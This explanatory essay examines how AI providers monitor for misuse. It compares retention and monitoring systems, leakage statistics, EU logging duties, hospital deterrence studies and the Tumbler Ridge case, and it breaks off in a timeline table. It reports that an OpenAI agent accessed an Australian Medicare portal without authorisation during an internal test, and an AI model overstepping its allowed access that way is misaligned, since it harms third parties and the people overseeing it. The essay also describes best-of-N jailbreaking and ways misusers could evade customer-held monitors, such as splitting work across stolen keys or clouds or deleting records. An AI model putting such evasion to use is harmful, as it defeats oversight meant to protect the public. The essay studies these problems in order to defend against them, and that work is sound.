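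Some dangerous work no longer requires a closed model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Refusing someone access to Claude or monitoring her use of it can't prevent such an attack if she can run GLM-5.3 herself.

Defenders can download open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

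Excluding defenders also does more harm when the lag is short. If a dangerous capability stays closed for four to seven months, a defender who waits three months for access loses between 43 and 75 per cent of the head start. Admitting defenders sooner doesn't guarantee that they use the time well, as the slow repairs after Project Glasswing showed.

Providers have some control over how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight developers can shorten the lag by using fraudulent accounts to collect a closed model's answers and training on them, and blocking this distillation may lengthen it. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much copying shortens the lag, so it is unclear how many months Anthropic's October defences could add.

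### Measuring leaks and lost defence

Outsiders need a leakage rate to judge how well restrictions hold. This is the share of approved accounts that the wrong people use in a given period. Providers should separately count fraudulent applications that passed vetting, stolen accounts, and staff who share access, because each has a different remedy. They should also report how long each leak lasted and who discovered it. If journalists or partners find most of the leaks, monitoring isn't compensating for the restriction's weaknesses.

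A low number of known leaks isn't enough to show that access restrictions hold. Even if 200 organisations went a year without a leak, and the provider would have noticed any that occurred, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent per organisation per year. In practice, providers will miss some leaks, but they can estimate how many by comparing two independent searches. Suppose the provider's monitoring finds 40 stolen accounts and the customers' own security teams find 30, with 20 on both lists. Monitoring found 20 of the customers' 30, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all stolen accounts, there were about 60, of which 10 are on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same conspicuous cases.

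The benefit lost by excluding defenders is harder to measure, because nobody records the flaws they would have repaired. Researchers could make a rough estimate from Anthropic's gradual expansion of Project Glasswing by comparing how many serious flaws the April and June members each repaired before the June members got access. But Anthropic chose the April group partly for the importance of its software, and the groups may have differed in other ways. A provider with more qualified applicants than it can admit at once could make the comparison much fairer by admitting them in random order.

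Researchers would also have to subtract what excluded defenders achieved with other models. If Fable found 100 flaws and GPT-5.5 would have found 80 of them, the exclusion delayed the discovery of only 20. Stamos's criticism suggests that such overlap might occur with simple flaws. Researchers could then count how many of the 20 remaining flaws attackers exploited before the defenders got access. A few exploited flaws in hospital or power-grid software might matter more than hundreds of minor flaws that nobody attacked.

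## Who keeps the records and who may read them

Monitoring that links requests over time depends on stored records. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a student, but the two together could be preparation for an attack. Software can connect them only if someone has kept a record of the first conversation until the second takes place.

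Storing less than the full text helps only partly. A provider could delete the text of each conversation and keep only a suspicion score. The scores would show if an account keeps asking for things the model refuses. But Houze's two conversations would probably both get low scores, and the scores wouldn't show that both conversations concern the same company.

Many customers can't easily let a provider keep such records. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, a bank's may contain information that could move share prices, and a hospital's may contain patients' records. Zero data retention (ZDR) suited these customers, although it always had exceptions. Under Anthropic's agreements, for example, files that a customer uploaded through one feature stayed on Anthropic's servers until the customer deleted them. But for ordinary requests, the provider kept nothing that its staff could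 read or compare with the next request.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Organisations with ZDR had to turn on retention for any workspace where they wanted to use those models. The previous terms still applied to their other workspaces and to all of Anthropic's older models.

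The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. The 30-day period was not unusual either. OpenAI also keeps API logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. The dispute was about organisations that had negotiated exemptions from this kind of default and were now losing them.

Anthropic gave several reasons. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work, and the pattern is obvious only when the variations are viewed together. Espionage and extortion campaigns are also easier to see across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. This reason is the hardest for those customers to dismiss, because even an entirely trustworthy company can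 have its credentials stolen.

Anthropic also limited who could read the records. By default, no employee could open a stored conversation. If automated systems flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted all records after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

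Anthropic argued that it had to keep data for a meaningful period, but not that the period had to be 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A 30-day record would have kept the beginning of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, whose first confirmed attacks came up to two weeks before Anthropic detected it. A one-week record could have lost those attacks. Neither period would be long enough to link the steps of an attacker who waited five weeks between them.

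In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it too. One competitor soon advertised that it would not adopt such a rule.

### What the customers objected to

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the new models under the retention rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use a supplier to store personal data if it has a legal basis and a suitable contract, so the article's claim that storing these firms' data with Anthropic would violate the GDPR is too strong as a general statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more cautious, calling retention by the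 provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

Much of the difficulty was administrative. According to Anthropic, a company that lets another supplier hold its data has to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. The company also has internal rules about how to store and audit sensitive material. A bank might be willing to do this for one supplier but not for every AI company whose models its staff want to try.

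Customers also objected to Anthropic's reviewers. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety, and they already have staff with the training and clearance to see it. They generally accepted that somebody should look at suspicious activity, but wanted their own staff to do it.

These objections come mostly from Anthropic's description of its talks with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security notes that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. A ten-person medical practice usually lacks the kind of security team that lets large buyers take over the reviewing.

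### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's change of policy

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that serious misuse may be visible only across several interactions. But it said software could look for such patterns while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure, so OpenAI could continue to offer zero data retention. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Next Web, interpreted the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

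Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the disagreement at that point was about who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider the alert.

Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also leaves the stored records with the customer. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that companies using EFS must still keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts instead of Anthropic's. CX Today nevertheless reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement.

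Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company later extended this exemption to Fable 5.2, which it designated on 9 November. The exemption covers a customer's own internal applications, and some products built on Claude may pass it on to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

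The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for the rule. In August the company called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, but from September it let some customers go without it for months. Blocking classifiers still checked each of these customers' requests. Anthropic may have judged that these organisations were unlikely to misuse the models, but they were large companies, and it had cited credentials stolen from such customers as a reason for keeping records. The exemption suggests either that Anthropic thought the added risk was tolerable for a few months or that it was unwilling to lose the business.

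#### What had launched by December

Both systems were in use by the end of November, though neither was available to everyone. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, as promised, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper that month. By 23 November its data controls page was directing readers to an appendix of that paper, so the paper was out by then.

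Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had already evaluated it privately. It worked on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud companies for the storage.

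Customers outside these arrangements still have the older terms. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* says the June rule still applies to non-enterprise users of Mythos-class models. A user's privacy from the provider therefore depends largely on whether she works for an organisation with bargaining power and a security team.

### How the two systems handle a conversation

Suppose a bank uses EFS, and one of its analysts asks Claude to examine a suspicious file. Anthropic's classifiers check the exchange as it happens, as they did under ZDR. The system then moves the prompt and response to storage that the bank controls and promptly deletes the temporary copies. Software regularly scans the stored conversations for patterns that suggest, for example, that someone is trying to develop cyber or biological weapons or has stolen a key.

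If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the conversations involved, but not their text. The bank's security team can load the case into the software that collects its other security alerts, use the ID numbers to find the conversations, and read them. The team then reports back to Anthropic.

With Private Safety Processing, software reads related conversations in the customer's storage. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.

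| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account, for 30 days |
| Encryption keys | With the customer | With the customer |
| What the software reads | Related conversations | A rolling window of conversations |
| What the provider gets | The category and severity of each alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
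| Who reads flagged conversations | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares them | The customer, which reports back |
| Who decides what to do | OpenAI can take enforcement action, and the customer can appeal | The customer decides how to respond, and Anthropic's enforcement rules still apply |

The systems differ most in what happens after an alert. OpenAI emphasised in its announcement that it can take enforcement action based on the signal. Anthropic emphasised in its first announcement that flags go to the customer, whose people "take it from there". By the time of the beta, Metz and Abdullahi both reported that Anthropic also gets some information, though not the conversations.

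OpenAI also has a version in which it stores the content itself. In August it said customers would hold the keys to this content and its staff would have no copy. Its November documentation calls this version Private Retention and says the logs are encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure. No person may review them unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this version on particular customers by declaring certain models ineligible for ZDR and telling them in writing beforehand.

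#### How much a key protects

A customer's encryption key stops outsiders from reading stored conversations, but it can't keep them from the monitoring software, which needs the decrypted text to find patterns. For example, a separate OpenAI feature lets customers keep the key in their own system, but they must let OpenAI use it to encrypt and decrypt. They can withdraw this permission, but until they do, they depend on OpenAI to use the key only as agreed.

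The promise that no employee sees the content therefore depends on what the software does with the text after decrypting it. Gogia thinks that the design is workable, since security companies have relied on derived signals for a generation, and that the hard part is verifying it. A bank that receives an alert labeled "cyber, high severity" can see that the alert contains no client data, but not easily whether the software sent other information elsewhere.

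Confidential computing could provide some of the missing evidence. It runs a program in an isolated part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the hardware also produces a signed statement of which program is running, so a customer can check that it is the agreed one. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy and would let a provider keep strong safeguards without routine human access.

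Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Misuse changes, so a provider has to update its detectors often, and a customer who has checked one version has to check the next. Appeals are hard because the provider may have to decide whether a flag was wrong without seeing what caused it.

OpenAI is trying to apply confidential computing to the model itself. On 25 November it announced a closed test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model processes them. The Russian-language report compares it to Apple's method for handling Siri requests in the cloud. If it works, it will close the gap left by ZDR, under which the provider still has a prompt in readable form before deleting it. Any monitoring will then depend entirely on software inside the protected hardware.

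### When the customer is the misuser

Leaving the review to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's stolen key, the bank wants to know, and it can find out faster than Anthropic whether one of its analysts sent the requests. This arrangement also works fairly well against a rogue employee, unless that employee is on the team that receives the alerts.

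Sending misuse warnings to the organisation using the system works badly if the organisation itself is the misuser. A front company set up to get access for a criminal group would learn that the software had detected its activity and receive the ID numbers of the flagged conversations. It could report that its staff had investigated and found nothing wrong, and then change its methods.

OpenAI's main answer is that it can restrict an account without the customer's agreement, based on the alert's category and severity. A customer who disagrees can appeal by sharing the relevant content. OpenAI also has a stronger power, which it calls Safety Retention. It can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content.

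Safety Retention makes the privacy promise conditional, which is sensible if the alternative is to let a suspected attacker review its own activity. But OpenAI gives the customer written notice first. This lets an honest bank object or stop sending sensitive material, but it also lets a front company leave before anyone reads anything.

Anthropic relies on several weaker checks. Its blocking classifiers and usage rules apply to customers with EFS as they do to everyone else, and Anthropic gets an alert when the software finds a pattern. It also decides which organisations are eligible, so a front company would have to pass as a legitimate business before it could keep its own records. The privacy arrangement uses access restriction to make up for weaker monitoring. For some of Anthropic's riskiest capabilities, members of its Cyber Verification Program still generally have to accept retention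 and human review.

Suppose a provider can't read flagged conversations, and ten of the 2,000 organisations eligible for access are fronts. In one month, the software raises severe alerts about nine of the fronts and about 2 per cent of the honest organisations, or roughly 40. The provider can't tell which of these 49 organisations are fronts. If it suspends them all, more than four in five of the suspensions are mistakes. If it accepts each customer's own explanation, all nine fronts keep their access.

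The provider could ask all 49 customers to show it the flagged conversations. Most honest customers would have good reason to agree, and refusing would be some evidence of guilt. But a law firm may have a duty to refuse. An outside reviewer with the right clearance, bound by the firm's confidentiality rules, could read the conversations and tell the provider only whether the alert was correct. Neither company proposes this in its announcement.

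A dishonest customer might also tamper with the records, which was much harder when the provider held them. A front company could delete a conversation before the next scan or revoke the software's permission to read it. The provider could guard against this by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, a short code calculated from the text that shows whether the text has changed but doesn't reveal it. If the stored conversations no longer matched the fingerprints, the provider could suspend the customer's access without reading them.

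Separate storage also makes it harder to compare customers with one another. Anthropic found coordinated accounts with Clio because their conversations were in one place. An attacker with keys stolen from 20 companies could send a twentieth of the work through each, so that every company's records looked nearly normal. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the patterns it wants to catch, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software can compare content held by different customers. If it can't, OpenAI has only alerts and account data to link the activity at the 20 companies, and activity that looks nearly normal may not trigger any alerts.

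### Models on another company's cloud

Many organisations use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of buying it from Anthropic. The June rule applied to them too, but for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stayed with the cloud company rather than going to Anthropic.

EFS continues this arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. This is convenient for a hospital that already keeps its records with Amazon. But if a detector fails or someone switches it off, Anthropic depends on Amazon or Google to notice.

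Someone misusing a model could also split a task between clouds. If Houze's suspicious user asked about the software flaw through Bedrock and about remote access through Google, neither company would hold both conversations. An employer paying for both accounts could connect them, but nobody could if the user had keys stolen from two different customers.

Developers further down the chain may keep no records at all. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* warns them that Bedrock's logging is off until they turn it on. These logs are the developer's own and are separate from the records that Anthropic's rule requires. Without them, a developer can't look back at what an end user did, and the end user may be the only person who intended harm.

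Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider whether cloud companies should monitor for misuse themselves. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss three methods:

- The cloud company could verify its customers' identities, although critics have argued that this conflicts with privacy rules.
- It could examine content automatically, and keep and inspect particular logs only when a highly accurate classifier indicates serious misuse, such as developing a pathogen.
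- It could watch for unusual amounts of computing, since a search for software flaws may use far more than ordinary work does.

Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. A worrying classifier result combined with a spike in computing use could justify opening a few raw logs, unless the activity fitted the known purpose of a verified user. This approach would keep much less data than a 30-day rule, but it would miss Houze's example. Neither of her conversations would set off a highly accurate classifier or use much computing, so there would be no log to open when the second one arrived.

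Customers who rent hardware and run their own models are even harder to monitor, because the cloud company never handles their prompts as text. Goemans and colleagues suggest that monitoring these customers may require advances in confidential computing, and doubt that it would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale.

### Logging duties in European law

Some organisations will have to keep logs whatever they agree with a provider. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. The Act calls whoever puts such a system on the market the "provider", which may be a software company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model. It calls an organisation that uses the tool a "deployer".

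Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the minimum includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result.
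- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise.
- Article 26 gives deployers the same six-month duty for the logs under their control.

Banks can meet these duties through the records they already keep under financial services law.

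None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed their obligations through the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

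The Act doesn't settle the dispute between Anthropic and its customers. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to keep everyone's prompts, and an "event" doesn't have to include the full text of a conversation. The duties cover only logs that an organisation controls, so a recruitment company could keep its tool's logs for six months while the maker of the underlying model kept nothing.

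Storage that the customer controls fits these duties well, because the deployer already holds the records. But a deployer that deletes everything after the 30 days Anthropic requires would fall five months short of the Act's six-month minimum if it relied on those records to comply. The deployer would also have to reconcile the Act with the GDPR, which forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Six months is easier to justify for a record of when and how the tool ranked a candidate than for everything the recruiter typed about her.

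### Breaches, court orders and other uses

The simplest privacy objection to logging is that it creates records that others can steal or demand. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, containing more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories. If logs are deleted after 30 days, a customer that sends 10,000 prompts a day has 300,000 of them in storage at any time. Deleting them after seven days reduces that to 70,000. A shorter retention period means one breach can expose fewer prompts, but it also leaves fewer prompts for a detector to link together.

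Moving the records to the customer's cloud account spreads this risk without removing it. A thief can no longer get every customer's conversations by breaking into one AI company. But some customers protect their storage badly, and an intruder inside a customer's network may find an archive of what its staff have asked an AI system.

Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. The order applied to consumer accounts and to API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement, and OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until 26 September 2025.

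People uninvolved in the lawsuit therefore lost a protection OpenAI had promised them. In November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names gives only partial protection, because someone who describes her job, town and illness may still be recognisable.

API customers with ZDR escaped the preservation order because OpenAI had stored none of their conversations. This is the strongest practical argument for ZDR, but it applies only partly to the new systems. A bank that keeps 30 days of conversations in its own account has records it wouldn't have under ordinary ZDR, and a court can order it to preserve them or hand them over. The bank at least learns of the demand and can contest it, which it might not be able to do if the demand went to its AI supplier.

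Once companies have records, they may also use them for purposes other than finding misuse. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarises an investigation by 404 Media, a technology news site, which found that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarised what each user wanted and rated possible answers, so that OpenAI could make the chatbot flatter users less and use fewer emojis.

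OpenAI removes names, addresses and similar details before the contractors see anything, but it told 404 Media that its filter can miss unusual identifying information, especially in short conversations. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. The setting that permits this use is on by default for consumer accounts. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever told users explicitly that contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly.

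Project Lily helps explain why customers want a technical barrier as well as a promise. If a provider rewrites its policy on what its staff may read, a customer who holds the records and the key can refuse to go along with the change. The case doesn't show that either company has misused records it keeps for safety. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission and uses data stored under EFS only for automated monitoring.

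## What records achieve after the event

Stored records can be useful even when detection comes late or not at all. People who expect a log to identify them may decide not to misuse the system. A provider can tell the police what it has seen, and investigators can use the logs to work out what happened and warn the victims.

### When the threat of punishment deters

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accidents: making people pay for the harm they cause, and imposing safety rules on them beforehand. Four things determine which works better:

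- Knowledge: if the people creating a risk understand it better than the regulator does, the threat of paying for harm lets them choose sensible precautions. If the regulator understands it better, rules work better.
- Ability to pay: someone who can't pay for all the harm has too little reason to avoid it.
- Escape: the threat is also weaker if the victim may never sue, for example because nobody knows who was responsible.
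- Administrative cost: a regulator has to apply rules to everyone, while courts deal only with cases in which harm has occurred.

In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. He thought activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

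Shavell was writing about accidents, but a simple calculation applies two of his conditions to deliberate misuse. Suppose a fraudster expects to gain *G* by misusing a model. Someone will identify and sue him with probability *q*, he would then owe *F*, and he owns *W*. If he weighs only the money, the threat deters him when

$$q \times \min(F, W) > G$$

If a wealthy fraudster expects to gain $20,000 and would owe $100,000 in a lawsuit, the threat of being sued deters him once *q*, the probability that he has to pay, passes 20 per cent. If he owns only $30,000, *q* has to pass 67 per cent. If he owns less than $20,000, no lawsuit will deter him. Prison can deter people without money, but only if the police can find them.

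For an anonymous user, *q* is close to zero, because the log leads only to a throwaway email address and perhaps a stolen card. He normally risks nothing worse than losing an account he can replace. Shavell's conditions therefore favour setting rules in advance for anonymous users, at least where the harm could be serious.

Verifying users' identities makes the same log a much stronger deterrent because it connects the log to a name. A penetration-testing firm also has assets and a reputation to lose. But the log still won't deter a state-backed group that the victims' courts can't reach, a thief using someone else's approved account, or a person who doesn't expect to survive the crime.

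The better approach depends partly on whether the user or the provider knows more about the risk. The provider writes the access rules, so it corresponds to Shavell's regulator. A tester knows better than the provider whether her client has authorised an attack, which is a reason to let her decide and hold her responsible afterwards. A hobbyist who gives an AI agent access to the internet may know much less than the provider about what the agent could do, so a rule in advance makes more sense. Penalties also lose some of their usual cost advantage, because a provider that relies on them has to log everyone's use to pursue a few people.

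### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have long given people wide access and checked what they do with it. A doctor who can't open a record in an emergency may be unable to treat the patient safely, so many hospitals let staff exceed their normal permissions and audit the access later.

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested the effect of telling staff that their unauthorised access to a patient's record had been noticed. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating, without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of their access. The email said that the hospital had identified the access and knew of no work-related purpose for it, and that unauthorised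 access was a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email. The hospital disciplined all 444, but only after the trial was over.

Four of the 219 employees who got the warning email (2 per cent) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40 per cent). The employees without a warning committed 326 further violations. About 27 per cent of these came within ten days of the first violation, so a warning that took ten days to arrive would have been too late to prevent them.

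The difference is very large, but the study has weaknesses. The title calls the trial non-randomised, but according to the methods section, the hospital chose at random whom to warn. The methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to the trial and was probably left over from another paper. The trial covered one hospital, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These problems make the exact figures less certain, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between 2 and 40 per cent.

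The trial also measured only repeat violations. All 444 employees had already opened a record improperly in a hospital that monitored access, so the logs hadn't deterred them. The trial can't show how many of their colleagues the logs deterred.

A survey at a medical centre in Taiwan, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, found that the more staff felt monitored, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the privacy rules. Perhaps the threat of punishment adds little for people who already feel watched, or perhaps they resent being watched. The survey used a convenience sample and asked about intentions, so it is weaker evidence than the trial. The paper recommends that hospitals tell staff about monitoring and make it as unintrusive as possible.

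Auditing becomes much harder if people constantly need exceptions. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose staff could override the normal limits on patient records. They found the overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian study that simulated such a system, concluded that a large hospital couldn't feasibly audit every override and checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

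Povey had suggested health care as a good setting for optimistic security, but the Norwegian hospital didn't meet his condition that users only occasionally need to take questionable actions.

#### What transfers to AI users

The trial's result probably applies best to verified people who use an AI system at work because, like the hospital staff, they have a named account, an employer and a career to protect. A message sent soon after an unusual request, saying that the provider has noticed it, takes almost no effort and might stop an employee who is starting to go beyond her approved work.

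The hospital knew which patients each employee was treating, an advantage that most AI providers lack. It later confirmed that every access in the trial was a real violation. In the earlier illustration with a million users, a provider that copied the hospital would send warnings to 95 misusers and 9,999 honest users. A warning does less damage than a ban, but it may still discourage people from asking legitimate questions.

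The misusers' motives may also differ. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, which suggests curiosity about a particular person. A criminal gang has more to gain by continuing, and it learns from a warning that it needs a new account or a better disguise.

A provider could test whether warnings reduce repeat violations by running the hospital's trial on its own users. It could warn a random half of the verified users whom its reviewers had caught in minor violations, then count how many in each half broke the rules again. It would also have to look for new accounts belonging to the same people, or it would wrongly count users who had switched accounts as having stopped.

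### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", but hadn't told the police.

OpenAI said it had identified the account in June 2025 through automated tools and human investigations. According to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

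CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that OpenAI judged that the account didn't meet it. OpenAI also said that reporting people too readily can cause distress through unannounced police visits and raises privacy concerns.

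Those reasons are serious because most people who write about violence will never attack anyone. Suppose reviewers confirm 1,000 disturbing accounts a year, and two of the users would later attack someone. If the provider reports all 1,000, the police investigate 998 people who would not have attacked anyone. If investigations prevent half of the attacks, the reports prevent one attack a year. That could be worth 998 mistaken investigations if they are careful and discreet, but that is less clear if armed officers arrive at each door. These figures are invented, and the right threshold for reporting depends heavily on the real ones.

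The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to defend. Someone months from acting may not have chosen a target or a date, so the provider may find nothing imminent when it reads the messages. After a ban, the provider can also no longer see what the person does next, unless it can recognise a new account. An imminence test therefore works worst for slow plans, although these leave the police the most time to act.

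#### The second account

According to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the RCMP, Canada's federal police, announced the attacker's name. OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had failed. When OpenAI found the account, it gave it to the police.

An identity check at sign-up might have connected the two accounts, but requiring one for every ChatGPT user would be a very broad restriction to address a rare danger. The provider could instead require identification only when a new account resembles a banned one. This would affect far fewer people, but it would fail whenever the provider didn't notice the resemblance.

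#### What critics said and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI executives met Canadian ministers in Ottawa later in February. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the ministers were disappointed by the lack of concrete changes and that Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation.

Two days later, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, that it would have reported the account under its new rules. The company had worked with mental health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts to refine its criteria, which now give it more room to report users who don't mention a target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural professionals help review difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and more local support for users in distress. Solomon replied that he hadn't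 yet seen a detailed plan for these commitments.

The changes address the main weakness of the old threshold. OpenAI said it had made them over the previous several months, so some may predate the attack. A provider that changes its threshold can apply the new one to accounts it has already banned, if it still has the records. Such a review might have led to a report in this case, although nobody knows whether the police could then have prevented the attack.

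At the time of the letter, OpenAI hadn't shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the original decision had been reasonable. In September, an American journalist published some of them and reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" about the company. If the journalist's report is right, monitoring could have looked for the attacker's requests for that advice as a signal.

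By July, British Columbia's government was exploring legal action, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI faces multiple lawsuits over the shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). Lawsuits could push providers to report more, since a company is more likely to face a claim over a missed attack than over a needless police visit. They could also make providers reluctant to monitor users, because a record that staff flagged an account is strong evidence against a provider that then did nothing.

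### The Medicare portal

Vetting users does not prevent harm that an AI system causes without being asked to. Such harm can occur even when the provider knows and trusts every user, particularly if they are its own staff. Limiting what the system can access may prevent it, since the principle of least privilege applies to programs as well as people. If those limits fail, the provider needs logs to find out what happened.

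In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
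|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
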